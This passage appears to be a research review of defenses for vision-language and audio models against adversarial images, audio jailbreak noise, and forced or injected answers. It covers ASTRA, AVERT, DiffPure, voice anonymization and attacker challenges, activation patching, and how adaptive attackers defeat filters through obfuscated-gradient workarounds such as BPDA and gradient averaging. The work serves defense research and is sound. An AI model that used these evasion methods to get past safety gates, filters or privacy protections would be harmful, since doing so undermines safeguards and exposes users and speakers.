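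GTM needs one extra forward and backward pass, which raised the time per input from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds in tests, compared with 7.22 for DiffPure. It masks tokens in every image, including clean ones. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8% on a test of very small objects in large photographs.

### Steering along one fixed direction

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) describes ASTRA, a method for stopping jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. ASTRA learns a single steering direction, v, in advance from 16 attacked images. It masks random sets of image tokens in each image and fits a linear model to find the 15 tokens that did most to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". The direction v is the average difference between the model's activations with and without those tokens.

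While the model writes its answer, ASTRA changes the activation h of each new token to

h' = h − α · max(0, cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖) · v/‖v‖

Here h₀ is the average activation over many ordinary inputs. The cosine measures whether the current activation has moved from that average toward v. If it has moved the other way, ASTRA leaves the activation unchanged. Otherwise, it subtracts a vector along the fixed direction v, with a length that depends on the input. For example, that length is 3 when h has length 10, the cosine is 0.3 and α is 1.

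ASTRA worked well for its original purpose, cutting jailbreak success on Qwen2-VL from 67.3% to 6.1% for attacks of size 16/255. Nguyen and colleagues then trained ASTRA's directions on their own data and tested the method on forced answers. The results varied widely by model. Average attack success stayed at about 81% on Qwen2-VL and 82% on Qwen2.5-VL, but fell to 22.9% on InternVL2.5 and 1.9% on LLaVA.

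One likely reason for the failures is that jailbreaks all lead to compliance, whereas a forced advertisement, a refusal and a random string have little in common that one direction could capture. This doesn't explain the better results on the other two models. On LLaVA, the steering also cut the score on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, from 37.6 to 19.0, so it may have stopped attacks partly by disrupting the model's answers in general. The steering caused no such loss on InternVL2.5.

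### How AVERT finds what to remove

AVERT, the defense that Nguyen and colleagues propose, works out new directions for every image. It looks for them in the attention heads of the language model. For each token, a head computes a value vector, which holds what other tokens will receive if they attend to it. The head's output at position i is the sum of these vectors weighted by attention:

z_i = Σ_m a_im v_m

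If an attack adds the same vector to the values of all image tokens, some of it reaches every word of the answer, whichever part of the image the model attends to. To test whether attacks do this, Nguyen and colleagues compared attacked images with their clean originals. Removing the average change in the values stopped 90% of VMA-style attacks and 54% of ImgHijack-style attacks. Removing a random direction stopped 8%.

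A defender doesn't have the clean original, so AVERT compares the input with typical clean images instead. For each head, the researchers recorded the mean output μ̄ over 273 clean images and a matrix B, which describes how much clean outputs usually vary in each direction. For a new image with mean output μ, AVERT computes

w = B⁻¹(μ − μ̄)

The vector w is the shift away from the clean mean, with more weight on directions in which clean images rarely vary. Suppose clean outputs have an average squared component of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, and the new image shifts the mean by 0.5 along both. Dividing each shift by the corresponding average gives w = (0.125, 2), which points almost entirely along the second direction, where a shift of that size is unusual. Removing w alone stopped 93% of VMA-style attacks and 43% of ImgHijack-style attacks, nearly as many as when the clean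 original was available.

The attacks that survive probably change different tokens in different ways, which an average would miss. AVERT therefore also looks for directions u in which the input has much more energy than clean images do:

λ(u) = uᵀCu / uᵀBu

The numerator is the average squared component of the new image's outputs along u. The denominator is the same average for clean images, plus a small constant that keeps it above zero. In the example above, if the new image had energies of 5 and 2, the ratios would be 1.25 and 8, so the second direction would count as more anomalous even though it has less energy.

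AVERT combines w with the directions that have the highest ratios and projects them out of the value vectors of all image tokens, in every head and layer. It leaves the value vectors of text tokens unchanged, so it does not directly affect the user's question. The edit is large, removing 16 of the 128 dimensions per head in Qwen2-VL, 32 in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, and 64, or half, in LLaVA.

### When AVERT acts

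The model also uses these directions for clean images, especially when it has to read text. AVERT therefore lets the model answer normally and applies the projection only if the answer fails one of two tests.

One test measures likelihood collapse. AVERT computes how probable each token of the answer was before and after the directions are removed, and averages the drop in log-probability over the three tokens that lost the most:

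collapse = average of [log p(token) − log p(token, directions removed)]

In Qwen2-VL, the gate flags an answer when the average drop in the three tokens' log-probability reaches 3.59, so the tokens became about 36 times less likely on (geometric) average. Using only three tokens helps the gate catch a short link that an attacker adds to a long, honest answer, because an average over the whole answer would hide the change.

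The other test measures whether the answer ignores the question. AVERT replaces the user's question with three unrelated ones, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks how likely the first four tokens of the answer remain:

independence = average of [log p(token, unrelated question) − log p(token, user's question)]

An honest description of a street becomes very unlikely as an answer to a question about France, so its score is strongly negative. A forced answer may remain almost as likely as before, so its score is near zero. The threshold for Qwen2-VL is −1.98, so the gate flags an answer if its first tokens keep at least 14% of their original probability.

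In one of the paper's examples, an attacked image made the model describe two zebras when the user had asked it to classify a city scene. The zebra answer scored 5.91 for collapse and −1.79 for independence, so it failed both tests. The model then answered again with the directions removed and called the picture a street scene.

Nguyen and colleagues set the thresholds to flag about 5% of clean answers. On their development data, the gate flagged 5.2% of clean answers and 99.5% of successful attacks. They used ImgHijack-style and VMA-style attacks to design the gate and choose how many directions to remove, so results on those attacks could somewhat overstate AVERT's performance. But they did not use self-interpreting images or tool-call injection in the design, and AVERT kept the success rates of both below 1% in every model.

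### Results on four models

In these tests, the attackers knew the model but ignored the defense. Each table cell gives average attack success, then utility retention over 13 benchmarks, both in percent.

| Defense | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 / 100 | 88.1 / 100 | 90.1 / 100 | 87.8 / 100 |
| DiffPure | 0.0 / 68.5 | 0.0 / 67.5 | 0.0 / 89.3 | 0.0 / 69.1 |
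| GTM | 1.8 / 90.4 | 0.6 / 91.2 | 0.1 / 80.3 | 0.1 / 95.4 |
| ASTRA | 81.4 / 100.5 | 81.6 / 101.8 | 1.9 / 73.9 | 22.9 / 97.4 |
| AVERT | 0.6 / 98.0 | 0.2 / 98.0 | 0.1 / 96.2 | 0.3 / 98.5 |

DiffPure seems to do much less damage to LLaVA than to the other models because this version of LLaVA could hardly read text even without a defense. It scored 3.0 on questions about scanned documents, which left little room for its score to fall. ASTRA's 101.8% on Qwen2.5-VL comes almost entirely from one captioning benchmark, so it isn't evidence that steering improves the model.

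The individual benchmarks for Qwen2-VL show where the losses occur.

| Benchmark | None | DiffPure | GTM | AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 93.3 | 14.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 83.6 | 18.4 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
| Web pages (VisualWebBench) | 60.7 | 17.8 | 36.8 | 59.7 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 84.0 | 40.5 | 72.4 | 82.6 |
| Text recognition (OCRBench) | 83.4 | 45.8 | 75.6 | 81.4 |
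| Open-ended questions (MM-Vet) | 62.4 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 59.5 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 82.5 |
| General multiple choice (MMBench) | 85.1 | 82.7 | 82.1 | 85.1 |

With DiffPure, the model retained an average of 34% of its score on the five benchmarks that require reading, and 97–99% on counting and general multiple choice. An operator who only needs a model to count objects or recognize scenes could use DiffPure with little loss of accuracy, but one who processes invoices could not use it.

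Some of AVERT's losses are larger than its average loss. Qwen2.5-VL's text-recognition score fell from 86.1 to 76.8, and LLaVA retained only 91% of its original score on open-ended questions. The gate flags long answers more often, and many of the benchmarks need only a letter, a number or a few words, so an assistant that mostly writes long descriptions would probably lose more than the averages suggest.

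On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers tested only ImgHijack. AVERT reduced its success rate from 95.2% to 1.7%, and GTM reduced it to 10.8%. All the attacks that succeeded against AVERT came from one setting, in which the attacker could change pixels by 64/255 and 20% of attacks succeeded.

AVERT is slower than the other internal methods because it scores each answer several times. Qwen2-VL took an average of 2.00 seconds per input without a defense, 1.88 with ASTRA, 2.37 with GTM, 4.25 with AVERT and 13.66 with DiffPure.

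### Would a gated purifier do as well?

DiffPure changes every image, while AVERT changes only about one clean answer in 20. The comparison therefore reflects both where each defense acts and how often it acts. Nguyen and colleagues did not test DiffPure behind a gate, but their other results allow a rough estimate of how well that would work.

Acting inside the model does not always preserve more utility than filtering. GTM and DiffPure both act on every input, and GTM retained 22 to 26 points more utility on the three models that read well, but 9 points less on LLaVA. CARE, another internal defense in the same tests, projects a fixed set of directions out of every input. It stopped every attack but retained only 5.4% to 55.6% of utility, much less than DiffPure on every model.

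AVERT's projection also reduces utility more when it acts more often. Raising the limit on how many clean development answers the gate could flag from 5% to 30% lowered utility retention on MM-Vet to 82.5%. Projecting on every answer would probably lower it further, toward DiffPure's 74% on the same benchmark. With the limit at 0.25%, the gate missed many attacks, and AVERT stopped only 78.6%. Much of AVERT's advantage in utility therefore comes from the gate. Gating head suppression in CLIP similarly preserved accuracy on ordinary photographs.

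A defender could use AVERT's gate but send the flagged images to DiffPure. If the gate flagged 5% of clean inputs, and those lost the average amount of utility under purification, Qwen2-VL would retain about 98.4% of its utility (1 − 0.05 × 0.315), compared with 98.0% under AVERT. These figures are too close to rank the two methods, but they suggest that gating would close nearly all of the utility gap between DiffPure and AVERT. A gated purifier would also be much faster than plain DiffPure, because only flagged inputs would need the extra 12 seconds or so.

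The purifier, DiffPure, might even give attacked users better answers. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often each defense both removed the forced text and led the model to answer the user's question. DiffPure did so for 75.8% of attacked inputs on average, AVERT for 64.1% and GTM for 63.2%. Most of DiffPure's lead came from ImgHijack, where about half of the questions were about something not in the picture. For example, a user asked for the breed of a dog in a photograph of a baseball player. After DiffPure, the model said there was no dog, as it did with the clean image. After AVERT's projection, it said the dog was a dachshund. AVERT had removed the forced answer, but the attack, the projection or both had left the model less able to identify what was in the picture.

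AVERT's projection is probably still the better repair for documents. It lowered the model's score on scanned documents by less than 1%. A gated purifier with a 5% flag rate would lower it by about 4%, because DiffPure cuts the score by 85% on the documents it processes. The difference would matter more for an attacked invoice, since the gate would flag it and the purifier would then erase the text the user asked about. The recovery results can't confirm this because they aren't broken down by how much text the images contained.

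Unlike plain DiffPure, a purifier with AVERT's full gate could not protect a closed model, because the collapse test needs access to internal activations. The test with unrelated questions needs only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which some providers might supply. This test would miss attacks that add a link to the end of an honest answer, because the first four tokens of such an answer depend on the question.

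Conditional intervention is most useful when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, DiffPure degrades the other 999, while AVERT's gate flags about 50 clean answers along with the attacked one. A flag is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and refusing to answer whenever the gate flags something would mostly affect honest users. Regenerating the answer is better because it often still gives those users something useful.

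### Attackers who know about the gate

Nguyen and colleagues also tested AVERT against adaptive attackers, but only on Qwen2-VL and with changes of up to 16/255. In one setting, they made 12 images meant to work for any question and tried each on 40 new questions. In the other, they made one image for each of 48 questions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the same images without and with AVERT.

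| Attacker's aim | Any question, no defense | Any question, AVERT | One question, no defense | One question, AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the removal | 84.4 | 25.8 | 75.0 | 22.9 |
| Survive the removal and evade the gate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

Attackers who prepared for the removal step succeeded about a quarter of the time, compared with 0.6% for those who ignored the defense. Attackers who also tried to evade the gate produced images that rarely worked even on the undefended model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the gate checks for signs that the forced answer itself produces, so hiding those signs also weakens the attack.

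The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In the setting with 48 questions, 16.7% is eight attacks and 14.6% is seven, so AVERT stopped about one of the eight that still worked. The low attack success rate against AVERT there reflects how hard the attacks were to make, and a better search might find more that work. With so few questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 27%. The setting with 12 images provides less evidence than 480 independent trials would, because the trials on each image are closely related.

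Allowing larger pixel changes could also help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested GTM against two adaptive jailbreak attacks. Doubling the size of the changes from about 32/255 raised one attack's success rate from 4.6% to 26.4% and the other's from 19.1% to 31.8%. ASTRA did worse in its designers' own test, where adaptive jailbreaks of size 16/255 succeeded against Qwen2-VL 58.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% without a defense.

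DiffPure's perfect score of 0% comes only from non-adaptive attacks, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test it against attacks designed to get around it. Fu and colleagues did test DiffCAP against adaptive attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. These attacks lowered LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA only slightly, from 25.1% on purified clean images to 21.7–24.3%. But they were designed to make answers wrong, not to force a particular text, and were allowed half the pixel change used against AVERT. *DiffAttack* (2023) has already defeated diffusion purification for image classifiers, so DiffPure's score against non-adaptive attacks is not a good reason to prefer it to AVERT.

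## Removing the speaker's voice and tone from speech

A speech recording carries the words, the speaker's identity and emotion, and any background sounds. A defender may want a model to receive only some of these, for example so that a company analyzing customer calls can't identify the callers. Transcribing the recording first removes the most, but it lowered one model's accuracy by almost nine points on questions about everyday recordings. Other filters replace the voice and keep the rest, but they protected speakers less well once attackers built better models against them. Inside speech models, projection removed much of the information about the speaker's identity and left the speech sounds almost untouched. The evidence that it could do the same for tone is weaker.

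### Passing on only the words

A transcription filter puts a speech recognizer in front of a language model, which then receives only text. Tone, accent and background noise reach the model only if the recognizer transcribes them. The words can still reveal who is speaking or contain a planted instruction.

In *GlobeAudio*, Tan and Zhang (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it gets transcripts instead of recordings. They collected clips of 20 to 40 seconds from YouTube, including street interviews, podcasts and news reports, and had native speakers of six languages and varieties write 5,637 multiple-choice questions about them. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a model that accepts audio directly, answered 72.1% of the questions correctly with the recordings. Its accuracy was 8.7 points lower with transcripts, and it scored 47.2% with neither. The transcripts therefore gave the model about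 65% of the accuracy gain it got from the recordings.

Tan and Zhang call this loss a conservative lower bound, because some questions depend on cultural knowledge that a transcript can help with. But they told the question writers to favor information conveyed by the sound itself, so an assistant that mostly sets timers and answers factual questions would probably lose less.

Some of the loss may also come from transcription errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.7% on the recordings and 72.0% when the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed them first. The loss was 15.3 points in Bengali, 13.5 in Chinese and 8.5 in English. Tone is unlikely to matter almost twice as much in the Bengali questions as in the English ones, so Whisper probably made more mistakes in Bengali. A better recognizer would recover that part of the loss, but not the part from missing tone.

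### Replacing the voice

Voice anonymization is a less drastic filter that produces a new recording with the same words in a different voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2024 competition in which 13 teams submitted 36 such systems. The teams had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion.

One of the organizers' example systems first extracts three things from the recording: a series of vectors for the speech sounds, the pitch over time, and one vector of 512 numbers for the voice. It then finds the 200 voice vectors in a collection of other speakers that differ most from the original, and averages a random 100 of them. Finally, a speech synthesizer combines this artificial voice with the original sounds and pitch.

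Anything the system copies from the original could still identify the speaker. The vectors for speech sounds may contain traces of the voice, so some systems replace each one with the nearest entry from a limited set, which discards small individual differences. Other systems transcribe the recording and have a synthesizer read the text aloud, and the simplest of these copy only the words.

To test a system, the organizers simulate an attacker who has recordings of a known person and wants to know whether an anonymized recording comes from the same person. The attacker uses a model to turn each recording into a vector and counts two recordings as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true matches missed equals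 the share of non-matches accepted. For example, if the attacker misses 50 of 1,000 true matches and accepts 1,000 of 20,000 non-matches, the equal error rate is 5%. A rate of 50% means the attacker does no better than guessing.

The simulated attacker also has a copy of the anonymization system. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) calls this attacker semi-informed. The attacker anonymizes the known person's recordings so that it compares two anonymized recordings. It also anonymizes 104,014 recordings from 921 other speakers and trains the matching model on them, so the model learns to use whatever traces of a voice survive.

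The table shows results for ordinary speech and four of the submitted systems, in percent. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a recognizer's transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Emotion recall is the share of recordings of each emotion that a recognizer identified correctly, averaged over four emotions, so random guessing would give 25%.

| Processing | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
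|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 1.85 | 71 |
| Blend of other speakers' features, plus the original emotion | 34.5 | 2.37 | 61 |
| Audio compression model that separates voice, words and emotion | 40.4 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Random mix of transcription and voice conversion | 41.3 | 3.2 | 47 |
| Transcribe, then read aloud | 49.5 | 3.75 | 30.6 |

Reading a transcript aloud hid the speaker almost perfectly from this attacker and added about two errors per 100 words, but it removed most of the emotion. The compression model seems to be a much better compromise. But its designers anonymized the attacker's training data differently from the test recordings, which may have weakened the attacker and made the system look safer than it is.

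A low emotion score is not reliable evidence that a defense has removed tone. The organizers wanted systems to preserve emotion, so they measured it with a recognizer trained on ordinary speech and did not retrain it on the anonymized recordings. A retrained recognizer might find emotion that this one missed. A design that gives the synthesizer only text is stronger evidence of removal, because the original tone never reaches the synthesizer.

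### Better attackers

The attacker in these tests had retrained on anonymized speech, but with one fixed type of model and untuned settings. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to build stronger attackers in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*. The teams attacked seven anonymization systems, four of which had reached equal error rates of at least 40% against the original attacker.

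The best attacks lowered the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25–44% of its original value. Against six of the systems, the most successful team started with a model that already recognized speakers in ordinary speech, then adapted it to the anonymized recordings with LoRA. Against the remaining system, the random mix of transcription and voice conversion, the winning team trained part of its attacker on a mixture of datasets and another part only on anonymized speech.

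The organizers concluded that they had overestimated the protection, although the best systems still kept the equal error rate above 25%. In the conclusion of their 2026 paper, they wrote that the rates of the four top systems fell below 20%, but this doesn't match the reported reductions, because subtracting 18 points from 40% leaves 22%.

An equal error rate of 25% offers useful protection in a large crowd. An attacker who compares one recording with 1,000 people would wrongly match about 250 of them and would miss the right person a quarter of the time. The same error rate offers much less protection when the attacker has only two suspects, or has several recordings of the same speaker to combine.

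The average can also hide the fact that some people are easier to identify than others. One system had an equal error rate of 34% for women but only 20% for men.

Speakers also differ in their rhythm and in how long they hold each sound. Tomashenko and colleagues cite several studies in which such timing revealed speakers after anonymization, so a system that copies the original timing can still reveal who is speaking. Transcribing the speech and reading it aloud discards the timing, but that system was not among the seven that the teams attacked, so its score of 49.5% is less certain than it looks. The words could also identify a speaker, especially in these tests, where the recordings come from audiobooks and one reader's passages may share characters and vocabulary. One team in the attacker challenge trained its model only on text, though it broke the rules by using a language model it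 had not declared.

### Removing the speaker inside the model

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) removed information about the speaker from a model's activations instead of from the recording. They used three networks that learned from unlabeled speech by predicting the next fraction of a second of sound. Each network produces a vector for every 10 milliseconds of audio.

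The researchers found the directions that represent the speaker by averaging each speaker's vectors and applying principal component analysis to the averages. Because each speaker says many different sounds, the averages mainly reflect the voice. The researchers found the directions for speech sounds the same way, averaging the vectors for each sound over all speakers.

The speaker directions were nearly perpendicular to the speech-sound directions. In the largest network, the cosine between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest speech-sound direction averaged 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees. Projecting out the speaker directions should therefore do little damage to the speech sounds.

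The table shows linear probes' error rates, in percent, before and after the researchers projected out all 40 speaker directions for a set of 40 speakers.

| Network | Wrong speaker, before | Wrong speaker, after | Wrong speech sound, before | Wrong speech sound, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | 0.45 | 82.30 | 25.18 | 25.37 |
| CPC-small | 10.21 | 84.69 | 36.47 | 37.20 |
| APC | 15.47 | 85.47 | 36.29 | 36.75 |

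The projection did very little harm. The largest network's vectors even became slightly better at distinguishing similar sounds across speakers, with errors on that test falling from 4.1% to 3.8%. But the projection did not remove all the speaker information. Guessing among 40 speakers would be right 2.5% of the time, and the probe on the largest network was still about seven times as accurate as that.

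A defender would have to protect speakers whose recordings were not used to find the directions. To test this, Liu and colleagues learned the directions from 251 other speakers and removed 57 of those directions. The probe's error rate rose only to 65.5%, so it still identified the right speaker more than a third of the time. Removing more directions made little difference and began to harm the speech sounds. Subtracting each recording's average vector instead hid the speaker slightly better, with 69.0% errors, but preserved the differences between sounds less well. That method needs the whole recording, whereas the projection can run while someone is speaking.

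These results are not comparable with the equal error rates for anonymized speech, because each probe was linear and used one vector at a time, while the attackers in the VoicePrivacy tests used neural networks and whole recordings. Three seconds of speech produces about 300 vectors, and an attacker who combined them would probably identify unseen speakers much more often.

*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) extended the analysis to more networks. The results supported the idea that perpendicular directions make speech sounds easier to extract, but suggested that spreading the sounds evenly over many directions may matter more.

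### Why tone may be harder to remove

Speaker identity and speech sounds separate well in those networks, but Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Heard but Not Heeded* that speaking style and words do not separate well in Whisper and three models that answer questions about audio. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. In all four models, a linear probe on the later layers of the audio encoder identified the style 82–85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

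The evidence for entanglement comes from an experiment on Qwen2-Audio, whose audio encoder passes information to the language model through a single linear layer called a projector. Koduru and colleagues retrained this layer to make the style easier for one classifier to recognize and the words harder for another to recognize. They then asked the model to describe the speaker's tone and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly its answers depended on the words and on the actual style. Dependence on the words fell from 0.234 to 0.203, but dependence on the style also fell, from 0.006 to 0.004. They conclude that style and words share directions in the encoder, so no linear layer can separate them.

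This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The language model's answers hardly depended on style before the retraining, which could explain the result even if the encoder stored style and words separately. The training may also have failed to find a solution that exists.

The result from Koduru and colleagues, if correct, is compatible with the 2023 result from Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues studied networks that learned to predict sound, while Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, which learned to transcribe. Liu and colleagues measured angles between average vectors and trained probes on the projected vectors, while Koduru and colleagues looked at a complete model's answers.

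Style is also more likely than speaker identity to be entangled with the speech sounds, because it changes how they are produced, while a speaker's identity stays the same throughout a recording, whatever the words. Whispering, for example, removes the vibration of the vocal cords, which is one of the main differences between "b" and "p". A direction that represents whispering could therefore overlap with one that distinguishes consonants. Even Liu and colleagues found two prominent directions that carried information about both the speaker's gender and the speech sounds.

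A direct test would be to project the style directions out of an encoder and count the resulting transcription errors. Koduru and colleagues did not run this test, because they wanted models to pay more attention to style. Until someone runs it, a defender has good evidence that projection can remove part of the speaker's identity, but little evidence that it can remove tone.

### A model can ignore a cue that is still there

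*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is unsafe to leave a model unprotected on the assumption that it already ignores the speaker's voice. The models received recordings together with a false written claim about the speaker. For instance, the prompt described a speaker with a woman's voice as an adult man. The prompt also warned that the description might not match the audio. Averaged over the models and types of claim, the models followed the false claim 78% of the time.

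Qwen2-Audio followed the prompt's claim about the speaker's gender in 95% of cases, even though it identified the gender correctly 99% of the time when the prompt contained no claim. A linear probe recovered the gender with 100% accuracy from layer 13 of the audio encoder onward, and the information still reached the language model. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would wrongly conclude that the channel was closed.

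Banerjee and colleagues also got the model to use the cue again by stopping each new word of its free-form answer from attending to the false claim in the language model's middle layers. Answers repeating the false gender fell from 100% to 43%, and answers giving the true one rose from 0% to 57%. For emotion, false answers fell from 100% to 38%. The test was small, with a 95% interval of 27–61% for the 43% figure, but the effect is large. Accuracy when the claim was true did not fall. Blocking the claim in every layer reduced false answers further but lowered that accuracy from 77% to 67% for emotion.

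A model can also encode a speaker's style without using it in its answers. When Koduru and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to describe a speaker's tone, it was right only 20% of the time and recognized whispering in 1% of cases. Yet a probe on its language model identified the style with 78–80% accuracy in every layer. Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a similar encoder but also learned to generate speech, recognized whispering 94% of the time. A defender who relied on Qwen2-Audio's apparent inability to recognize tone could lose that protection by switching to the newer model.

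Information about voice and tone may fade in the later layers of some models. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for age, gender and emotion worked well in the first seven layers of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model, then declined until they were close to chance. But Koduru and colleagues' probe for speaking style still reached 74% in the last layer of the same model. The results may differ because of the attributes tested or the probes used, since Yang and colleagues had only 100 recordings for each category. Even where their probes fail, voice and tone may already have influenced the model's processing in the early layers.

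Yang and colleagues also showed that developers can reopen the channel. They fine-tuned the first 15 layers of two models on pairs of recordings with the same words but different speakers, and the models then took the speaker's voice into account more often. They wanted this because the right answer can depend on who is speaking. A child who asks how to get a ball off a roof may need a different answer from an adult, and a model can't distinguish the two if the voice has been removed and it receives only the words.

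### Noise that makes a model comply

Attackers can also exploit the audio channel without using tone or voice. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) added quiet noise to recordings of 246 harmful requests in three voices. They used the model's weights to adjust the noise to try to make the model comply. This worked 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni. Random noise of similar strength never worked, and neither did the unaltered recordings.

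The obvious filter, a noise-reduction program, raised the share of attacks that failed on Qwen2-Audio from 20.5% to 99.2%, but it also removed sounds that the model needed to answer ordinary questions.

Djanibekov and colleagues instead use activation patching, which replaces some of the model's activations with those from a cleaner version of the recording. They overwrite only the units in the feed-forward layers whose activations differ most between the two versions. They tried this in the audio encoder and in the language model, replacing up to 20% of the units. They also tried setting the most affected units to zero, which worked less well.

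The table shows how the defenses affected ordinary recordings. Another language model scored the usefulness of Qwen2-Audio's answers from 1 to 10. The last two columns give word error rates in percent.

| Defense | Usefulness | Errors, clear speech | Errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.77 | 2.64 | 5.25 |
| Noise reduction | 6.28 | 3.40 | 6.80 |
| Added random noise, weakest setting | 5.96 | 7.25 | 21.30 |
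| Patching 10% of the audio encoder | 6.41 | 2.86 | 6.27 |
| Patching 5% of the language model | 6.80 | 3.15 | 5.89 |
| Patching 20% of the language model | 6.83 | 3.66 | 6.69 |

Patching the language model preserved the full usefulness score, while noise reduction retained 93% of it. Patching had a smaller advantage for transcription, and that advantage depended on the setting. On clear speech, patching 20% of the language model caused more errors than noise reduction did.

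Patching stopped up to 99% of attacks, about as many as noise reduction. But in that test, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activations from the original recording without the attack, which a real defender would not have. They did this to measure patching separately from the quality of the noise-reduction program. For the tests on ordinary recordings, they took the activations from the program's output, as a defender would, so they never measured safety and usefulness under the same conditions. Traces of an attack that survive noise reduction would also be in a defender's replacement activations, and the attack could still act through the units that patching leaves alone.

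Another weakness of the safety figure is that the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the answer contained no sign of compliance, so a meaningless answer counted as a success. The usefulness scores make it unlikely that patching produces nonsense for ordinary recordings, but they don't measure its effect on attacked ones.

Patching is also slower than the filter it depends on, because it needs both the noise-reduction program and about three times the model's usual computation. ARGUS avoids most of this delay because it needs no cleaned copy, though Lu and colleagues tested it on a different kind of attack.

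Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their test was demanding because the attacker had full access to the model. However, the attacker optimized the noise against the undefended model, so the test was not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the defense could include the noise-reduction program and the patching in the optimization, and search for noise that still works after both. The filter's 99.2% result has the same limitation.

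Transcription might be a simpler way to stop these attacks. When the researchers gave the harmful requests as text to the language models underlying the two speech models, neither language model complied with any of them. If a separate recognizer transcribed the speech correctly, the language model would therefore receive a request that it refuses. The attacker would have to find noise that makes the recognizer write different text that gets the language model to comply.

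## What happens when the attacker knows the defense

Most of the attack success rates compared so far come from attackers who ignored the defense. When researchers tailored attacks to published filters, the filters usually lost most of their protection. The main exception is a high-noise diffusion purifier, which kept a shopping agent's accuracy at 81% in a November 2026 test. Researchers have run far fewer such tests on suppression inside a model, and its protection also shrank in those.

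### Filters for image classifiers

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five filters against images whose pixels an attacker had changed slightly. The three simple ones were JPEG compression, reducing each color to 3 bits, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 enlarged crops. The other two rebuilt the image. Total variance minimization discards a random half of the pixels and fills them in as smoothly as possible, and image quilting replaces every part of the image with similar patches from a library of a million clean ones.

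The classifier was right on 76% of clean photographs and almost none of the attacked ones. Cropping the attacked photographs raised its accuracy to 40–60%, and the two rebuilding filters raised it to 30–40%. In later experiments, Guo and colleagues also trained classifiers on filtered images. Their best defense stopped 60% of attacks when the attacker had the model's weights and 90% when the attacker did not, but even attackers with the weights did not know about the filter. Guo and colleagues expected their best filters to work against attackers who did know, because an attacker could not calculate a gradient through the filters or predict their random steps.

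Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested that expectation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. With the strongest of the five filters in place, their attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% using the smallest pixel changes that Guo and colleagues had considered. The attacks could also make the classifier choose any wrong label the attacker wanted.

### What obfuscated gradients are

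An attacker can use a gradient to work out how the model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A defense obfuscates gradients when it makes this information useless but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The attack then fails because it can't find a harmful input, even though one still exists.

Rounding is an easy example. Suppose a filter rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel with a value of 100 becomes 96, and so does one with a value of 101, so the gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing. But at 112 the rounded value jumps to 128, which could change the classification. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real filter g and then pretending, only when they calculate the gradient, that it passes changes through untouched:

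gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

If the model f responds to a brighter pixel, an attacker using this approximation keeps raising the pixel's value, which crosses the threshold after a change of 12. The method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works because a filter's output has to resemble its input for the model to remain useful.

Randomness obfuscates gradients too, since a gradient calculated for one random crop may be wrong for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Another group had defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding its images, and had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging lowered that classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

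Long calculations cause the same problem, because a gradient that passes through hundreds of steps can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. PixelDefend, a forerunner of diffusion purification, used an image-generating model to redraw each picture. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the six worked inside the model, by randomly setting activations to zero in every layer, and its accuracy fell to 0%. That defense did not target any particular information channel, but its failure shows that moving a defense inside the model does not avoid the problem. The other two defenses trained the classifier on attacked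 images, and the better one kept 47% accuracy.

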